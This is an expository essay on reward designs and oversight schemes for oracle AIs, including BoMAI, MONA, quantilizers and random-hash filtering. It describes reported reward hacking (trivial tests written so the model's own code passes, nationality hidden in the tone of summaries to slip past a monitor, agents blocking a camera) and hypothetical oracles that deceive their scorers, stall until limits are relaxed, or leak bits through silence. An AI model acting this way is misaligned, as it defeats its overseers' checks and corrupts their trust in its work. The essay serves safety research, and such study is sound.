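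The proof assumes that every dangerous explanation, if it is accurate enough, needs more memory than the true one. The evidence is thin. Cohen and colleagues found that, among AI programs with above-median results on a public leaderboard, those for larger simulated environments used more memory. The result also concerns only the long run. The follow-up paper, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), offers only informal arguments about how BoMAI would behave before it became almost certainly harmless. Nobody can build BoMAI, because it would have to simulate the whole world alongside many alternatives.

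The locked room doesn't suit the foundation's grant, because the panel scores a year of research done outside the room, whereas BoMAI's operator must give every reward before leaving. So the operator can reward only what seems convincing at the time, and the AI can write any text to convince them. Cohen and colleagues accept this but argue that such deception isn't dangerous, because people can discover the fault and try again. For example, a better-informed team could hear a new proposal and then, in a separate episode, ask BoMAI for the best argument that the proposal will fail. This works for a flawed proof, but not for a convincing recommendation that does lasting damage once people follow it.

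### Training one step at a time

Researchers at Google DeepMind have tested a short horizon on actual language models. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, wanted to prevent a model from using an early step of a task to corrupt the score it gets at a later one. MONA stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each step to increase the total reward for the whole task, so it reinforces an early step that makes a later score easier to win. MONA adjusts each step only to increase

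r_I + r_A,

where r_I is the immediate reward for that step and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The model can still learn to carry out long plans, but only if each step looks useful to the overseer in advance.

In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It earned one reward for correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem, and another for the share of tests its program passed. Because the model already solved such problems well, the researchers told it to program badly so that it had something to learn.

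After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the model had learned to cheat. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and a program that returned its input unchanged. With MONA, the model earned less of the measured reward but wrote better programs, according to separate tests that it never saw. The researchers trained ten models with each method.

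The second experiment concerned loan applications. The model first summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers had rigged the data so that the "correct" decision always matched nationality but matched the applicant's finances only 70 per cent of the time. A right decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that didn't use nationality could earn at most

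0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4.

Ordinary training exceeded this limit. The data marked English applicants for rejection, and the model described their finances in more doubtful terms than the same finances of Welsh applicants. It then based its decision on the tone of its own summary. A second model, which checked the summaries for references to nationality, found almost nothing to penalise. When the researchers changed only the stated nationality, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply. The MONA model earned about 0.4, and the change had little effect on its performance. These results were consistent across five training runs for each method.

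An accident suggests that the penalty didn't teach the ordinary model to hide its reasoning. In one run, the researchers mistakenly rewarded references to nationality, and the model still hid the information in its tone. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began.

The third experiment used a simple grid on which an agent earned a reward of 1 for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera was supposed to end the episode after the first box. Agents with a long horizon learned to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole, while MONA agents pushed in one box, as intended. Agents that started out always blocking the camera also stopped doing so after MONA training.

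The protection depends on where the approval comes from. In a variation of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues gave each summary to a separate model that no longer learned, and used the result of its decision as the approval. The summarizing model again hid nationality in the tone of its summaries, because this led the other model to make the rewarded decision. The two oracles with five bits each have the same problem when people score the first by the final result. Under MONA, people would instead judge the first half before the second exists, by whether it seems useful to them.

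That judgement limits what the model can achieve, because people won't approve of a brilliant step they don't understand. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of the time, which they considered weak enough to monitor. MONA also doesn't stop a model from deceiving its overseer within a single step. A one-answer oracle has only one step, so MONA doesn't prevent a team's work from impressing the panel more than it should.

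*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) tried the grid experiment with approval from simple classifiers trained to judge the agent's moves. The original calculated approval from an ideal strategy. The agents didn't block the camera, but this may only mean that the classifiers were too weak to teach them anything. Training was also short, at most 3,072 steps compared with about a million in the original.

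Even with perfect approval, MONA only removes the reward for planning ahead. Farquhar and colleagues warn that if developers succeed in giving a model a character of its own, it may carry out plans that this training never encouraged. Their experiments measured behavior within an episode, so they don't show whether a language model would give up reward in one episode to gain more in the next. Krueger and colleagues measured this kind of trade-off with their two-option test, but in much simpler learning systems. A similar test for an oracle would have to include real opportunities to influence later scores, because without them an oracle that cares about the future behaves like any other.

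## Which rewards keep the answer list safe?

If training produces an oracle that maximizes only the reward for its current answer, it will choose the option with the highest expected reward, even if that reward is high for a bad reason. A list is therefore safe under a given reward only if that option is acceptable to carry out.

Whether an answer list is safe depends on the reward as well as the answers. A list of twenty company names may be safe when the reward is a rank that a stock exchange publishes, but not when the reward is a rating by people whom one of the companies could hire.

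Reviewers can't check the top option alone, because they need the oracle to tell them which one it is. They have to consider each option and ask whether they would be content to carry it out if it came top. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest an easier way to build a list by estimating the length of the shortest harmful message and allowing only shorter ones. That doesn't keep out harmful options, since the name of a bad research team can be as short as the name of a good one.

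In the grant example, suppose 19 of the 20 teams are honest. Their work would be worth between 0.34 and 0.70, in steps of 0.02, and the panel would score it correctly. Team 20's work would be worth only 0.10, but once funded, the team would win over the panel and score 0.95. An oracle rewarded with the panel's score names team 20 every time. So does an oracle rewarded under the random comparison or the hybrid, because neither stops a funded team from winning over the panel.

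### A bet that the oracle can decline

In one entry in *Contest*, the operators ask the oracle whether an earthquake of a certain size will strike a certain area within a certain time. If the oracle answers "No", or doesn't answer in time, the operators shut it down without a reward. If it answers "Yes", they wait until the time is up, then give it a reward of 1/p − 1 if the earthquake happened and −1 if it didn't. People choose p beforehand.

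If the oracle thinks the earthquake has probability P, the expected reward for "Yes" is

P · (1/p − 1) − (1 − P) = P/p − 1.

The expected reward for "Yes" is positive only if P, the oracle's estimate of the chance of an earthquake, is greater than p, the threshold people chose. Since "No" earns zero, the oracle answers "Yes" only in those cases. With p = 0.2, a correct "Yes" earns 4 and a false alarm earns −1. The expected reward for "Yes" is then 0.5 if the chance of an earthquake is 30 per cent, and −0.5 if it is 10 per cent.

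The reward for a correct "Yes" becomes very large when the event is rare. With p = 0.001 it is 999, which conflicts with keeping a low ceiling on the reward. Multiplying the rewards for correct and wrong "Yes" answers by p fixes this. They become 1 − p and −p, so the expected reward is P − p and the oracle makes the same choice.

The entry restricts the bet to disasters that the answer can't affect. When the answer does affect the event, the relevant P is the probability of the event after people have read "Yes", because "No" earns nothing whether or not the event happens. So the oracle can gain by making a "Yes" come true, but not by making a "No" come true.

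That gives people some control over which outcome the oracle helps bring about. The bank in the earlier example almost always does what the published forecast predicts. Suppose p is 0.5. If the regulator asks whether the bank will fail, "Yes" earns 0.99 on average, and the oracle causes the run. If the regulator asks whether the bank will stay open, "Yes" earns 0.98 on average, and the oracle calms the depositors. The regulator can avoid a run by asking about the outcome it wants.

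The same feature makes the bet useless for warnings that people can act on. Suppose a bridge has a 60 per cent chance of collapsing this month, but engineers who hear "Yes" will repair it and cut the chance to 1 per cent. With p = 0.2, "Yes" has an expected reward of −0.95, so the oracle answers "No", nobody repairs the bridge, and it probably collapses.

The foundation could apply this idea by adding "fund nobody" to its list, with a reward of zero, and setting the reward for naming any team to the panel's score minus 0.5. The oracle would then decline if every team would score below 0.5. But it would still name team 20, because the reward for doing so is 0.45, compared with 0.20 for naming the best honest team. Letting the oracle decline helps when the list has no good options, but it doesn't prevent the oracle from choosing an option that the panel scores too highly.

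### Limiting how strongly the oracle can favour an option

Another entry in *Contest* keeps the reward unchanged but limits how the oracle can choose an answer. People start from a default distribution, which gives every possible answer some probability. The oracle submits its own distribution, and a program draws the answer from it. The oracle may not give any answer more than c times its default probability.

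Suppose the default gives each of the 20 teams an equal chance, so no team's chance can exceed c/20. If c is 1, every team must have exactly one chance in 20, and the oracle can decide only whether people get an answer. If c is 20, the oracle can put all the probability on one team, which makes it an ordinary low-bandwidth oracle. If c is 4, no team can have more than a 20 per cent chance. The oracle then gets the highest expected score by giving 20 per cent to each of the five top-scoring teams, so team 20 wins the grant one time in five. In the entry, each doubling of c counts as one more bit of influence for the oracle.

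For a short list, a program can check the limit by reading 20 numbers. The entrant had much larger sets in mind, which people can define mathematically but can't search, such as all the proofs of a theorem. For these sets, the oracle must prove to a simple checking program that its distribution respects the limit. The scheme's safety depends on the assumption that a random answer from any 1/c of the set would be safe. The entrant's own example of where this might fail is the set of programs that predict some sequence well, because a random one could be dangerous even though a careful team might find a safe one.

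When the oracle can't meet the limit, it gives no answer, and people will be tempted to raise c and try again. An oracle that cooperates with itself across episodes could stay silent until c was large enough for its own purposes, which the entrant called disastrous. With 20 teams, the oracle can always meet the limit, so people aren't tempted to raise c, and silence would be suspicious.

### Picking at random from the best few

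Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had already studied this kind of restricted choice. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her work on quantilizers, systems that rank their options by expected score and pick at random from the top fraction q of a default distribution. If the default gives 20 teams equal probability, picking from the top five means q = 1/4. A maximiser always picks team 20, which has the highest expected score. This quantilizer picks it one time in five, and a random draw from all the teams picks it one time in 20.

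The general guarantee takes one line to derive. Let D(a) be the default probability of option a, and let h(a) be its hidden cost, meaning how much worse the option is than its score suggests. A quantilizer picks option a with a probability Q(a) of at most D(a)/q. If no hidden cost is negative, then

Σ Q(a) · h(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a) · h(a).

The quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times that of the default, which means at most 10 times for the top 10 per cent and 100 times for the top 1 per cent. Team 20 has a hidden cost of 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85, so the expected hidden cost is about 0.04 for a blind draw, 0.17 for the quantilizer and 0.85 for the maximiser.

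People need a default distribution whose average hidden harm they could bear even if it were four times as large, but they don't need to know which option is bad or why. For the foundation, this means being content to award the grant by lot, which the hybrid also requires. If one team on the list would destroy the foundation, a random draw already has a 5 per cent chance of picking it, and four times that, 20 per cent, is not a safe limit.

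The default can instead weight actions by how likely a person is to take them, as MIRI suggests. If the foundation's old committee would have chosen team 20 only 1 per cent of the time, a quantilizer based on that committee chooses it at most 4 per cent of the time. But if team 20 also fools the committee, which would then choose it 30 per cent of the time, it fills the top quarter of the distribution by itself and the quantilizer chooses it every time. So the default must come from people whom the bad option doesn't fool.

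To get this behaviour from an oracle, the foundation can have it submit five names to a program, which draws one at random and deletes the rest. The reward is the score the panel later gives the drawn team's work. The expected reward is the average of the five teams' expected scores, so the oracle submits the five with the highest. The program deletes the other four names because a set of five can carry almost 14 bits of information, compared with 4.3 for one name. Even an oracle that favours team 20 for reasons other than the reward can't give it more than a 20 per cent chance of being drawn, as long as it can't influence the draw.

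The foundation can combine this with the hybrid. In an erasure, it funds a team drawn from all 20 and rewards the oracle with that team's score if the team is one of the five the oracle named. The oracle then gains nothing from self-fulfilling answers, and team 20 gets the grant in only a fifth of ordinary episodes. When ε is 5 per cent, the foundation also tests one of the oracle's picks in one episode in 80, rather than one in 400.

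### What the guarantee costs

If a twentieth honest team, worth 0.32, replaced team 20, a maximiser would choose a team whose work is worth 0.70 to the foundation. The quantilizer's choice would be worth 0.66 on average, and a lottery's 0.51. The quantilizer would keep most of the benefit of asking the oracle because the best few teams are nearly as good as the best one.

The loss is larger when one option stands out. This table shows the average value of the work under three assumptions about team 20, which scores 0.95 in each.

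| Selection rule | Team 20 deserves its 0.95 | Team 20's work is worth 0.10 | Team 20 does damage worth −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the top team | 0.95 | 0.10 | −5.00 |
| Random pick from the top 5 | 0.73 | 0.56 | −0.46 |
| Random pick from the top 8 | 0.68 | 0.57 | −0.07 |
| Lottery among all 20 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

A quantilizer can't distinguish a brilliant option from an overrated one, so it limits the chance of picking either. The best fraction to sample from also depends on how much damage the overrated option would do, which nobody knows. If the damage would be severe, the foundation does best to ignore the oracle and pick an option at random.

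*When to use quantilization* similarly concludes that, in general, imitating the default is best for many rewards, and quantilizing is better only if some fairly common options clearly beat the average. The post also restates Taylor's proof that no other rule offers a better guarantee from the same information. If people know only that the default's average hidden cost is at most k, all of that cost might come from a single option. If the default chooses evenly among 20 options, that option's hidden cost could be as high as 20k. Any rule that settles on one option might choose that one, including rules that subtract a penalty for unusual options from the score, since these usually settle on one option too.

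It is simpler, and almost as good, to draw several options from the default and take the best of them, as *Explained simply quantilizers* suggests. The foundation could draw four of the 20 teams at random and show the oracle only those names. Team 20 would be among them 20 per cent of the time, as with the quantilizer. On the list of 20 honest teams, the winner would be worth 0.64 on average instead of 0.66. That small loss seems worth accepting to avoid handling a secret list of five.

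The guarantee fails if options can also have large hidden benefits. Suppose one team does dull monitoring work that would eventually prevent an epidemic, and the panel would score it 0.40. A lottery funds this team one year in 20, but a rule that picks from the top five never does. According to *When to use quantilization*, if hidden losses and benefits are both unlimited, only imitating the default exactly has any guarantee. If losses have a limit but benefits don't, maximising may be better. The post leaves open whether Taylor's assumption fits important real tasks, and says the answer now depends mostly on experiments.

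Taylor also found that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. If the foundation makes ten yearly grants in this way from the same list, team 20 wins at least one 89 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent under a lottery. If each grant does its own separate damage, the expected total is still at most four times the lottery's. But if the damage comes from a particular combination of ten answers, the factors of four multiply, and the bound becomes 4¹⁰, about a million times the lottery's. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions but assumes that each decision does its damage independently. A dangerous message split across several short answers breaks that assumption.

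### When people don't trust the oracle to pursue its reward

A quantilizer deals with a flawed score. Simon Fischer (2024), in *How to safely use an optimizer*, considers an oracle that finds answers good enough to meet a stated goal but may choose among them for a purpose of its own. If the flawed goal were the only problem, he says, people could give every good-enough answer the same score and add random noise to break the ties. An oracle with its own purpose would need a stronger restriction.

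His method is to shrink the set of permitted answers at random. People choose a random hash function, a rule that sorts all possible answers into m bins, and accept an answer only if it is good enough and falls into bin 0. A program can check both conditions. Let S be the set of good-enough answers and D the dangerous ones among them. Each answer has a 1/m chance of landing in bin 0, so the probability that any dangerous answer does so is at most

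|D| / m.

On average, |S|/m good-enough answers land there, and the probability that none does is less than m/|S|. The method therefore works if m is much larger than |D| but smaller than |S|. Suppose a million answers are good enough, 100 of them are dangerous, and m is 10,000. About 100 good-enough answers remain, and the chance that any of them is dangerous is at most 1 per cent. If m is about |S|, roughly one good-enough answer remains, and the oracle has almost no choice left. According to Fischer, this approximates a quantilizer with an even default.

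A list of 20 is far too short for this method. If five teams would score well enough, team 20 among them, and m is 4, then team 20 lands in the bin a quarter of the time, and about a quarter of the time none of the five does. The foundation also has no program that can check how a team would score before funding it. The method suits long answers that a program can verify, such as mathematical proofs.

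In the comments, the writer gwern objected that dangerous answers may not be rare. He imagined asking for a plan to cure cancer that involves setting up databases. Every plan leaves the default passwords in place, because security has nothing to do with curing cancer, and the oracle's own files leak onto the internet. None of the plans is malicious, but plans are unsafe unless somebody works to make them safe. Fischer replied that it would still help greatly to face only accidents and not a superintelligent opponent. gwern answered that when so many plans are unsafe, a tiny amount of malice is enough, such as a preference for the less secure of two common databases. Another commenter pointed out that an oracle with two surviving answers can only choose between two whole plans selected by chance, so it can't pick the one detail that matters most.

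The disagreement is largely about how common unsafe answers are. If 30 per cent of good-enough plans are unsafe, a random plan is unsafe 30 per cent of the time, but an oracle choosing between two random plans has at least one unsafe option 51 per cent of the time. If only one plan in a million is unsafe, that chance is still only about two in a million. A quantilizer's guarantee that the risk will at most quadruple is also useful only when the original risk is small, because four times 30 per cent is more than 100 per cent. One commenter doubted that dangerous answers could be rare for the most ambitious tasks, because these usually involve technology powerful enough to take over the world.

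Another commenter, Lucius, noticed that the oracle can still send one bit per question by answering or staying silent, and wondered whether a kilobyte sent this way, over about 8,000 questions, could be enough to conquer the world. Fischer agreed that this was a problem, and thought it would be worse if people responded to silence by lowering m. An oracle could then withhold good answers until m was small enough to let a dangerous one through, just as it could wait for a higher c in the contest entry. He suggested comparing several different oracles, which would all have to withhold the same answers to avoid detection. He called the technique a measure of last resort and would prefer that nobody built such an oracle.

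### The schemes side by side

In this table, "winning over the scorers" means raising the score by changing the judges or their standards instead of doing better work. The entries apply to an oracle that cares only about its current episode.

| Scheme | What the scorers see | Do self-fulfilling answers pay? | Does winning over the scorers pay? | How often people must try an option | What the list must satisfy |
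|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for the named option | Its result, and that the AI named it | Yes | Yes | The named option, every time | The top-scoring option is acceptable |
| Comparison with a random option | Both results, and which one the AI named | Yes | Yes | Two options, every time | The top-scoring option is acceptable, and every option is fit to try |
| The same comparison, blind | Two unlabelled results | No, if the pick stays secret | Yes, through the option's own effects | Two options, every time | The top-scoring option is acceptable, and every option is fit to try |
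| Counterfactual oracle | The outcome, but not the answer | No, if it is the only oracle | Not through the answer | Only in erasures, and only if the outcome needs a trial | No list needed |
| Hybrid | The result of a random option | No, if the scorers know about the lottery | Yes, through the option's own effects | One random option per erasure | The top-scoring option is acceptable, and every option is fit to try |
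| Forecasts with weighted random trials | The result of the option tried | Yes, if people read the forecasts | No, but such an option may still get the best forecast | One option each time, with some chance for every option | The option with the best forecast is acceptable, and every option is fit to try |
| Shares in the result | The result of the recommended option | Yes | Yes | The recommended option, every time | The top-scoring option is acceptable |
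| Rating an option that nobody carried out | A description of the option | Not for the option they rate | Only if an option mainly raises its own ratings | Never for the rated option | People can judge the options in advance |
| Two rival forecasters | The outcome | Sometimes, if both settle on the same forecast | Yes, if the scorers repeat a forecast that both give | The chosen option, every time | The option with the best forecast is acceptable |
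| Predictor trained on fixed data | Nothing after training | No | No | Never | A separate rule screens out harmful choices |
| Operator in a sealed room | What the AI writes during the episode | Not through events outside | Yes, inside the room | Never | No list, but mistakes must be reversible |
| Approval of each step in advance | The step, before its later effects | Not through later scores | Yes, within the step | Never for the approval | Overseers can judge each step |
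| Bet with a way to decline | Whether the event happened | Only "Yes" | Only for "Yes", if people judge the event | Never, but people must wait after a "Yes" | A "Yes" that comes true is acceptable |
| Capped distribution or quantilizer, top 5 of 20 | The result of the drawn option | Yes, but each option comes up at most one time in five | Yes, with the same limit | The drawn option, every time | A blind draw is acceptable even at four times its hidden cost |
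| Random subset of a long list | Nothing, since a program checks the answer | Not if the program's check ignores later events | No | Never | Dangerous answers are far rarer than good-enough ones |
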